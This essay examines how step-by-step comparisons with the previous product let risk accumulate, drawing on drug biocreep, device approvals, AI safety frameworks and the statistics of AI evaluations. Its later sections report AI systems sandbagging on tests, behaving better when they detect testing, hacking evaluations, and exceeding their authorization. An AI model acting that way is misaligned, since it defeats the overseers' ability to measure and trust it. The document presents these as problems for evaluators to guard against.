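Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that developers state how much risk would be too much, and an AI budget could build on such limits. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than some number of percentage points. Each limit would apply to one model at a time. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. A hundred independent decisions of that size would add up to about 1 percent, so someone would also have to track the total.

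The main difficulty is that the entries might be wrong. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, and even they treat their totals as approximate. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions alone, and warn that risk limits may encourage companies to produce low estimates. They recommend using such limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety to allow for poor estimates. A margin helps if the errors are moderate, but if a risk estimated at 0.01 percent could really be 1 percent, a single release might use up the whole budget without anyone noticing.

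A budget for the chance of one disaster would also leave out harms that build up without any accident. Raman and colleagues expect the most likely insidious harms to come from the combined effect of many AI systems in critical areas, for example through widespread discrimination or job losses. Regulators would have to measure those harms directly.

A risk budget may also have to cover several developers. If each is allowed a 1 percent risk, ten developers could together create a risk of nearly 10 percent. If they share a single 1 percent allowance, the first to release a model can use it all, so a regulator would need a fair way to divide it.

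Finally, everyone has to measure added risk from the same starting point. A nuclear plant's total includes the effects of its earlier changes, so the owner cannot reset it by making another change. If a regulator looks only at marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with what already exists, and nobody records the total, each new release can add the full permitted amount of risk, however much earlier releases added.

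## Approvals that compare each product only with the last

To judge added risk, you need a reference point, meaning an earlier item or fixed standard to compare the new item with. If the reference point moves forward with every approval, a limit on each increase does not limit the total. Suppose the official lets each release act without review for at most 15 percent longer than the last approved one. If each release acts for 13 percent longer than the one before, all 100 pass. If she instead limits every release to 1,000 times as long as release 1, release 57 passes, at about 940 minutes, and release 58 fails, at about 1,060. To write the second rule, she has to decide how much time without review is acceptable in total, which she can ignore when writing the first.

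### Drugs that are almost as good

Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. Once a disease has an effective treatment, it is often unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with an existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a chosen margin. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug because it is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

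Suppose drug A cures 70 percent of patients, 50 percent recover on a placebo, and the margin is 2 points. Drug B may then cure only 68 percent. If B becomes the standard, drug C may cure 66 percent, and so on. After ten generations the rule has permitted a loss of 20 points, and the newest drug may be no better than a placebo. A margin that shrinks along with the benefit slows the loss but does not stop it:

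| What each new drug must do | Lowest cure rate allowed after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Come within 2 points of the last drug | 50% |
| Keep 90% of the last drug's advantage over placebo | 57% |
| Come within 2 points of drug A | 68% |

These are the lowest rates the rules allow, not forecasts. To pass, a drug needs a trial result that rules out a loss larger than the margin, and a drug that is exactly 2 points worse has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Ten such drugs in a row are extremely unlikely to pass. But a drug that is 1 point worse would pass about half the time in a trial with 17,000 patients in each group, so companies that kept proposing such drugs could lower the cure rate by 10 points in about twenty trials.

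This is easier in badly run trials, because patients who switch treatments partway through make the two groups' results look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent if 10 percent of participants switch.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials, the first against a placebo and the other ten against an approved drug. A new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's benefit. They ran each set of assumptions 1,000 times. When each drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next, biocreep was rare. Drugs with little or no benefit were approved in at most 6 percent of runs, and in most settings in fewer than 1 percent.

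The results were worse when a drug's benefit changed between trials. In one version, the share of patients who could respond to this type of drug fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent, as might happen if patients whose existing treatment worked stopped volunteering. Ineffective drugs were then approved in up to 16.3 percent of runs, and much larger trials only reduced this to about 10 percent. In one setting, the rate rose from zero to 23 percent when new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, rather than varying around a fixed level. If the analysts also ignored the uncertainty about how well the approved drug worked, the rate reached 48 percent in the worst case. Chains that ended with an ineffective drug usually began with an inflated estimate of the first drug's benefit.

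There is less sign of biocreep in real trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and found, to their surprise, that the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average". Across 174 trials, Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, put the typical chance that an accepted treatment was really worse than the old one at 56 percent, assuming that 69 percent of the candidates were worse to begin with. If only half were, the average chance falls to 36 percent. The margins screen out some inferior treatments, but whether treatments get worse over time depends mainly on what companies submit.

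### Updates to medical software

A company can update software every month, far more often than it could develop a new drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules under which a company could update diagnostic software without a new review each time. They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

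In the first simulation, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the company alternated which one it lowered. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both fell from about 79 percent to about 72 percent when updates were compared with the last approved version, but stayed at about 78 percent when updates were compared with the original.

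Comparing updates with the original is not always the better rule, and in the second simulation it did worse. The software started at about 70 percent and improved over fifteen rounds, after which the proposed updates alternated between worse and better. Comparing with the original let the software lose much of its improvement, because a much worse update could still beat the first version. Both measures ended at about 75 percent, compared with 80 percent when the rule compared updates with the last approved version.

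Feng and colleagues therefore required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. They also divided a fixed allowance for mistaken approvals among the tests, as a risk budget divides risk. This policy kept both measures at about 78 percent in the first simulation and 80 percent in the second, but good updates took longer to approve. When the software was improving quickly, sensitivity averaged 75 or 76 percent over the whole run, compared with 77 percent when each update was tested only against the last version. The policy also worked badly when the patients kept changing in ways that altered which version was better. Feng and colleagues doubted that any automatic rule could limit mistakes forever without blocking too many improvements, and suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years.

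### The ancestry of a hip implant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a process called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), and so may its own predicate, in a chain going back to devices sold before Congress created the system in May 1976.

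The test doesn't allow a new product to be even slightly worse than the last, so in principle products should not get worse over time. But companies could often show equivalence without a clinical study, and in those cases nobody measured whether the new product was worse.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain back from the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included 52 versions of the cup that fits into the pelvis, and many of the predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later the Australian joint registry reported that surgeons were having to repeat the operation unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the share of patients needing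 another operation within five years at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Even a device that its maker had recalled could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

The implant is an imperfect example of biocreep. In a chain of drug trials, the first drug has beaten a placebo, and each later trial yields some data. Much of the implant's chain had no measured starting point, and a company could claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices, even though the combination might behave differently from any of them. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from gradual change and how much from a few bad design choices. Still, the implant's ancestry shows that equivalence at every link was very weak evidence of the last device's safety.

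The FDA has since closed this route for metal-on-metal total hips. According to its *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, manufacturers have needed premarket approval, the strictest form of review, to sell one since May 2016. But premarket approval does not always require a randomized trial, as Redberg pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

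The wider system has changed less. In 2018 the FDA considered publicizing devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push companies toward newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after critics said that an old implant may have decades of safety data, while newer software may have better security. Newer predicates would also have moved the reference point forward faster, which helps only if devices are improving. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA instead advises companies to prefer predicates that perform as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The advice is not binding, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance as "under construction".

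The FDA has adopted an arrangement for AI similar to the one Feng and colleagues studied. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance that lets a manufacturer get a plan for future updates approved and then make those updates without a new application for each. Congress had already blocked one possible chain of comparisons. Under a 2022 law, a company seeking clearance for a new device may use as its predicate the version of a product from before such updates, but not an updated version.

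### Marginal risk in AI safety frameworks

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve safety frameworks and found that several companies consider a model's marginal risk, which they measure relative to their competitors. They warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

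Sometimes the definition of the danger itself contains the reference point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles the levels of hacking ability at which companies say they will act. Amazon's level requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include AI models, every capable model that a rival releases makes the level harder to reach. Meta's scenarios involve attacks at significantly less than the black-market price, which will fall if AI makes hacking services cheaper. OpenAI's "Critical" level does not depend on rivals' releases, because it describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

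The main argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a single developer's decision changes. If anyone can already download a model that gives a hacker the same help, withholding another protects nobody and keeps it from honest customers. The same reasoning, which is correct but incomplete, made only the extra 5 percentage points count against release 58 in the slippery-slope example.

Every developer can use this reasoning at once. Suppose ten developers each release a model that has an independent 10 percent chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk is about 65 percent. But given the other nine models, the tenth adds less than 4 percentage points, because in most cases where it would cause the disaster, another model would have done so anyway. Each developer can truthfully say this about its own model, yet the ten shares add up to only about 39 of the 65 points. If the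 other nine models were riskier, the tenth would add even less, so a developer who reasons this way finds its own risk easier to justify as the world gets more dangerous.

Limits on marginal risk also do little to control how fast risk grows, because a developer can split a large increase into small ones, the same way it can stay under a de minimis threshold. Two developers can also take turns, each releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the other's last one. Whether 4 points or 65 is the right number depends on who is deciding. A developer acting alone controls only the 4 points, but a regulator who can stop all ten, or developers who can agree to stop together, control the whole 65.

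The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

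The last condition prevents the simplest kind of race, in which two companies take turns weakening their safeguards. If both followed it, neither could go below the other. But it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and a careless company that has made no such promise can keep lowering that level. The condition about overall risk does little to prevent this, because OpenAI would measure any increase from a level of risk that the rival's release had already raised.

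### The European rule on similar models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more careful rules for comparisons. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of nothing else about it that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability do not count if they add no material risk.

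The rule blocks most chains because it restricts which models can serve as the reference. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. Suppose model A has passed the full assessment and model B qualifies as similar to A. B has gone through only the lighter process, so on the most natural reading the developer of model C cannot cite B and has to compare C with A. That comparison includes the differences already accepted between A and B.

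There are two ways around this. First, models from before the Code can serve as references without having been through its full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 did for hip implants. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the developer to know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, a developer can put model B through the full assessment and make it the new reference. This is reasonable if the assessment determines whether B's total risk is acceptable, but the developer largely defines what "acceptable" means. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on how well its framework defined the risk it would tolerate.

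### What a fixed reference point costs

Drug regulators often use placebo as a fixed reference point even when nobody in the trial takes it. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, gives an example in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If earlier trials suggest that the existing drug beats placebo by between 10 and 16 points, a margin of 4 points preserves at least 6 of the 10 points researchers can count on. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying margins at least partly to the existing drug's original placebo trials, not only to its result in a later comparison with another drug.

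This method relies on old trials, which go out of date as patients and care change. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found the most biocreep in that situation. Adding a placebo group to the new trial could solve the problem, but some patients would then go without a treatment that works. The EMA considers that hard to justify unless the disease is brief or progresses slowly.

An AI developer could likewise compare people who use a new model with people who have only a search engine, or only the tools available on some fixed date. This would reveal growth in risk that a comparison with last month's model hides. But it would also count help that people can already get elsewhere against the new model. A regulator who applied this test strictly might block a careful company's model while equally capable ones remained free to download, which would lose the model's benefits without reducing the danger.

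A limit on total risk doesn't require choosing an earlier product for comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want democratic institutions rather than AI companies to set such limits. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. This limit stays the same when someone builds a slightly worse reactor. But applying such a limit to AI would require an estimate of the total risk, which a developer may find much harder to produce than evidence that a new model is about as dangerous as the last one.

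A regulator can consider both the increase in risk from a change and the total risk, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. From the marginal risk, she can see how much refusing one release would achieve. If the total is already too high and refusing that release would hardly reduce it, she has a reason to act on all the developers together rather than to approve one more model.

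## Changes between model versions too small to measure

A developer can honestly test every release for increased danger, find none, and still end up with a far more dangerous model if each increase is too small for its tests to detect reliably. Suppose the official is worried about hacking, and the developer tests every version of its model on 500 hacking problems. The first version can solve 60 percent of such problems. Each of ten updates then raises the true success rate by 2 percentage points, so the last version can solve 80 percent.

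### Ten steps of two points

A score on 500 questions is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a success rate of p on n questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

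At 60 percent on 500 questions, this is 2.2 points. A tester who compares two versions has to allow for the error in both scores:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For versions that score 60 and 62 percent, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since equally good models would produce a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. Here the gap would have to be at least 6 points to be significant.

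Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of given size will usually reveal, where "usually" tends to mean 80 percent of the time:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the observed gap will exceed the threshold about four times in five.

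| True success rates | True rise | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | 2 points | 8.6 points | 9% |
| 78% and 80% | 2 points | 7.2 points | 12% |
| 60% and 68% | 8 points | 8.5 points | 75% |
| 60% and 80% | 20 points | 7.9 points | Over 99.9% |

The total rise is about seven times its standard error. If the first and last versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 100 billion tests.

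A developer who makes only the ten version-to-version comparisons has about a 30 percent chance of finding no significant rise in any of them. Statisticians usually advise requiring stronger evidence from each test when running ten, which would raise that chance above 80 percent. Without the stricter requirement, a single significant result is weak evidence, because ten comparisons between identical models would produce at least one significant rise by chance more than 20 percent of the time.

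### Finding no significant difference

If two versions score 60 and 62 percent on 500 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. The developer can correctly report "no significant difference", but this doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. The developer could also make that result more likely by using fewer questions. With 50, the minimum detectable effect is about 25 points, so even the full rise from 60 to 80 percent might go undetected.

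An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that any rise in hacking ability is smaller than a margin the official chose in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. Testing with too few questions now makes the developer more likely to fail. If the official accepts a rise of up to 3 points, a developer whose versions scored 60 and 62 percent would fail, because it could rule out only a rise of more than about 7 points. Even if the versions were equally good, the developer would need about 3,300 questions per version for an 80 percent chance of passing.

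An equivalence test against the previous version can still allow biocreep, since each of the ten rises is under 3 points. Someone also has to justify the 3-point margin by working out how much harm a rise of that size could do, which can't be calculated from standard errors.

### More precise comparisons

The easiest way to make a comparison more precise is to give both versions the same questions and compare their answers one by one. If the questions are unusually hard, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less. Suppose the new version solves 6 percent of the questions that the old one failed, and fails 4 percent that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference falls from 3.1 points to 1.4, and the minimum detectable effect falls to about 4 points. Miller calls this kind of improvement "free", since the tester needs no extra questions. The tester does need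 the individual answers, so an outsider who sees only the two totals cannot make this comparison.

Testers can also ask each question several times, because a language model may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, unlimited attempts would only lower it to about 6.6 points, because 198 questions are still a small sample.

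METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers learn nothing by repeating a task that the model always solves, which helps explain why small changes between model versions are hard to measure.

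Miller advises against turning off the randomness in the model's answers, because doing so changes the behavior under test and can make the score less precise. In one example, it triples the smallest variance that a tester could reach by repeating the questions.

Adding questions reduces the standard error, but testers need four times as many to halve it. Under the assumptions in Miller's 198-question example, they would need about 8,700 questions to detect a 2-point rise if the model answers each question once, or about 2,800 if it answers each ten times. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect a 3-point difference under more favorable assumptions.

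The questions also have to be reasonably independent. If several are about the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test called DROP, which made the test about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

### Measuring the whole series

Testers need less precision if they compare every later version with the first. With 500 questions for each version, they would have about a 50 percent chance of detecting the rise after three updates and over 90 percent after five. The developer has to keep the first version working and run it under the same conditions as the new one.

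Testers can do better still by using all the scores. Fitting a straight line to the eleven scores would give an estimated rise of about 2 points per version, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. But they would get this much precision only at the end of the series, when the most capable version might already be in use.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, lets them keep a running total as versions arrive. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For the hacking test, the rule might be

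new total = old total + (latest score − 60 − 1), or zero if this is negative

The 60 is the first version's score. Subtracting one more point each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up in the total. If the next four versions score 62, 64, 66 and 68, the totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16. A tester who investigates when the total passes 10 would therefore investigate at the fourth update. If the model were not improving at all, she would have a false alarm only about once in several hundred versions.

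CUSUM charts are especially useful for detecting a small rise that persists. Suppose the score rises to 63 percent and stays there. A tester comparing one new version with the first would have only about a 16 percent chance of detecting the difference, but the running total would grow by about 2 points per version and pass 10 at the sixth version.

The method depends on an accurate starting score. If testers measured the first version's success rate as 60 percent when it was really 62, the total would tend to grow by a point per version even if nothing had changed. Testers should therefore measure the first version more thoroughly than the later ones.

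### What developers report

Error bars on AI test scores were rare in 2024, when Miller, who worked at Anthropic, explained how to calculate them. Developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether its lead was statistically significant. One exception, Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, included confidence intervals, but Miller thought some were too narrow and others too wide.

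Miller showed why this matters with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two tests, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The test Galleon leads on has 5,000 questions, while one of the other two has 164 questions and the other has 250 problems translated into ten languages.

Developers now often show error bars, but according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the bars commonly extend only one standard error each way. Such an interval contains the true score only about 68 percent of the time. Two scores may not differ significantly even if their bars do not overlap, though readers tend to assume they do. If the bars are equally long and just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart, but a significant difference takes about 2.8 when the models'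 errors are independent.

A composite index combines many tests into one number, which averages out some of the chance variation in each. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives three models' scores on one such index, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*: 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 beat Astra 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used another composite index, with a different scale, and put Fable 5.1 five points ahead of Astra overall.

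The two indices therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. This disagreement may come from which tests each organization included and how it combined them, and error bars that reflect only chance would not account for those choices. A 2-point lead on either index is weak evidence that one model is more capable in general, and even weaker evidence about any particular danger.

Equal scores can be just as misleading. Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61 on its general index and put Astra 2 points ahead on its coding index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. That change was an improvement, but an official who relied on the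 general index could miss a change for the worse in the same way.

### The width of time-horizon estimates

METR's time horizon is a widely followed measure of progress. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

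The interval was so wide because testers need failures to put an upper limit on a model's ability, and METR had few tasks that the model could not do. Only 19 of METR's roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the organization meant it literally when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

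This problem is older than Opus 4.6. In March 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model solved about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but none of those lasting two to four hours. The few tasks in the longer group pulled the estimate down.

The estimates also depend on how METR fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This better record reduced its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fell more steeply without the odd failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

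*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the intervals widen by another 14 percent if they include uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. As with the hacking test, the long-run rise is much easier to measure than the difference between two neighboring models. It is less certain whether the trend has changed. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress had become roughly twice as fast, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

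Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

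### Tests that have become too easy

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to a sensor that works only within a certain range. If the questions are too hard, weak models all score near zero. If they are too easy, strong models all score near 100 percent, and testers call the test saturated.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even its newly expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

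OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor far better at exploiting software flaws could score no higher on ExploitBench, so the developer could truthfully report no increase even if the new model were much more dangerous.

Ordinary error bars don't show that a test is saturated. When a model scores 98 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is only 0.6 points, less than a third of what it is at 60 percent. The score looks more precise, even though large gains in ability now hardly change it.

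Testers who write harder questions should give them to the old models as well as the new one. If they retire the first version together with the first test, they lose the fixed reference point and can compare only recent versions with one another.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Standard errors cover only chance, and differences in how people run a test can be much larger. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two results recorded by the operator of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the operator's standard software and 99.9 percent with software adapted to the provider's system. A developer who tested an old version with the better setup and a new version with the worse one could easily hide a real improvement.

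METR reported that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better then. It also warned that capable models may deliberately underperform on tests of ability. If a model that could solve 80 percent of the hacking problems deliberately solved only 62 percent, a test with 10,000 questions would give a score within about a point of 62, and the narrow interval would make this underestimate more convincing. METR is considering ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested, as well as more realistic test settings, though it does not know whether such settings are feasible.

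Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the AI agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR uses automated tools and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to correct the scores.

If both versions held back or cheated to the same extent, the difference between their scores might still be a fair guide to the change in ability. But newer models may be better at recognizing tests. A new version could then be more capable than the last but get the same score because it held back more.

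## How people classify items seen one after another

Even with accurate test scores, reviewers have to decide whether to call a model "dangerous", usually after judging a series of similar models. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of this task by showing people long series of colors, faces or drawings. The order of the series affects which word people choose, but not always in the same direction.

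When people see the items in random order, how often they choose one word over the other changes gradually along the series. Égré (2026), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, illustrates this with a model in which the height needed to count as "tall" varies between judgments, with an average of 180 centimeters and a standard deviation of 5. A man of 175 centimeters would count as tall about 16 percent of the time, and a man of 185 centimeters about 84 percent of the time. People also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about questions such as whether an elevator is a vehicle. An order effect is an additional change in answers caused by the order in which people see the items.

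### Persistence and contrast

Philosophers call it a forced march when someone has to classify every item of a sorites series in order. Suppose the official has judged the 100 releases in random order and usually calls those up to number 57 safe enough. She then judges them again in order, once from release 1 upwards and once from release 100 downwards. If the point at which she changes her answer depends on the direction, her judgments show hysteresis.

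In positive hysteresis, or persistence, she keeps using her first label past the usual boundary. In negative hysteresis, or contrast, she gives it up early. With a shift of seven releases, the highest release she calls safe enough would be:

| Order effect | Going up from release 1 | Going down from release 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 57 |
| Persistence | 64 | 50 |
| Contrast | 50 | 64 |

Regulators normally meet new products in the upward direction, so persistence would delay the verdict "dangerous" and contrast would hasten it.

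### Experiments with colors

Raffman and the vision scientists Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown asked people to classify shades between blue and green. Participants could answer "blue", "green" or, if neither word suited, "?". Égré's *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* reports that people kept their first label longer, and that they switched from "blue" to "green" at a significantly different point than from "green" to "blue". Both individual and group results showed this pattern. According to Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*, Raffman uses this persistence to explain how competent speakers get through a forced march.

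Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley looked for the same effect in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013) and mainly found the opposite. In two studies, people classified squares whose colors ranged from green to blue or from yellow to orange. They gave up the first label early, both when choosing between two color names and when answering yes or no about one. This early switch did not appear when people matched colors instead of naming them, which suggests that the order changed how they used the words rather than how the colors looked to them.

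The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Raffman later reported both effects. In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017), Raffman describes persistence and enhanced contrast in how ordinary speakers applied vague words when only the order of the items changed.

### Why the direction might vary

The choice of answers could account for some of the difference. Suppose someone always calls shades 1 to 40 blue, answers "?" for shades 41 to 60, and calls the rest green. Going up, she first says "green" at shade 61, and going down, she first says "blue" at shade 40. An experimenter who recorded only these two points would see persistence, even though the order had no effect on her answers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Égré also describes shades that people called "blue" when coming from one end and "green" when coming from the other.

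A better explanation is that a person's last answer pulls the next one toward it, while the items just seen push the next one away, as lukewarm water feels cool after hot water. Van Geert's thesis tries to separate these two influences in *Chapter 4 Hysteresis and adaptation*, using series in which one image gradually turns into another. The results in *D Appendix Chapter 4* show both influences when people classified unfamiliar shapes. When people had to tell shapes apart, only the pull toward the earlier perception appeared.

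If the pull moves the official's switching point by ten releases and the push moves it back by three, the net shift is the seven releases of persistence in the table. If the push is stronger by seven, the result is contrast. If they are equal, an experiment will show no order effect, even though both affect the official's judgments. Small changes in the task, such as a longer pause between items, could therefore reverse the result.

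Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explained this differently, using strict-tolerant logic, in which borderline cases meet only the weaker of two standards. On their account, someone who has been calling shades green by the strict standard will stop using the word at the first borderline shade, which comes before the usual boundary.

Order can also change perception itself. In experiments that Égré describes, the psychologist Howard Hock and colleagues flashed dots at two diagonally opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle, then at the other two. Viewers see the dots moving either vertically or horizontally, usually along the shorter side. As the experimenters gradually changed the rectangle's proportions, viewers kept seeing the original direction of movement past the point where they would normally see the other. Hock and colleagues concluded that this was a change in perception, since viewers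 were never in doubt about what they saw. A safety reviewer is often in doubt about a borderline system, so the experiments with color words are probably the closer comparison.

### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied how people classify items when one kind becomes less common. The items came in no particular order, whereas in the experiments on hysteresis they changed steadily from one end of a scale to the other. In the first experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, 50 percent of the dots came from the blue half of the range in the first 200 trials, and the experimenters then reduced this share, eventually to 6 percent. This group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

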